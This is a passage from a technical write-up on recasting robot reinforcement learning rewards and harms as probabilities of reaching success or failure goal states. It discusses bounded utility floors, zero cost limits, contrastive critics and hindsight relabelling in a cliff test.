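The conversion can't represent unlimited harm, because rescaling requires a worst case. If the designer sets the floor at −10, a trip that injures ten people scores the same as a trip that injures one. The bounded utility in GUBS similarly makes severe injuries indistinguishable. Castagnoli and Li Calzi argue that any realistic set of outcomes has limits, but the designer still has to know the limit in advance, and setting the floor lower to be safe compresses the ordinary outcomes further. For a harm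 that no number of deliveries could justify, a cost limit of zero works better.

Real robots never record a visit to g₊ or g₋, so the contrastive critic of Eysenbach and colleagues, which learns from states later in recorded trajectories, would have no examples of either. The designer has to either simulate the lottery on every recorded move, using that move's rating, or collect new data with the lottery built in. ICLR Blogposts collected a separate set of 100,000 moves in this second way. *Arrive and Survive* avoids an explicit failure state because so many trajectories would share it that it would need special treatment among the negative examples, and because nobody would command it as a goal.

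In the cliff test, goal-conditioned Q-learning did about equally well with and without hindsight relabelling, probably because a trajectory that reaches some ordinary square teaches the agent little about reaching g₊. Relabelling is also harder for a robot with many destinations. After the conversion, the outcome of an action depends on the commanded goal, since leaving a parcel at the dock gives a high chance of reaching g₊ only if the dock was the destination. The designer would have to rate the trip again and run a new lottery for each substitute goal.
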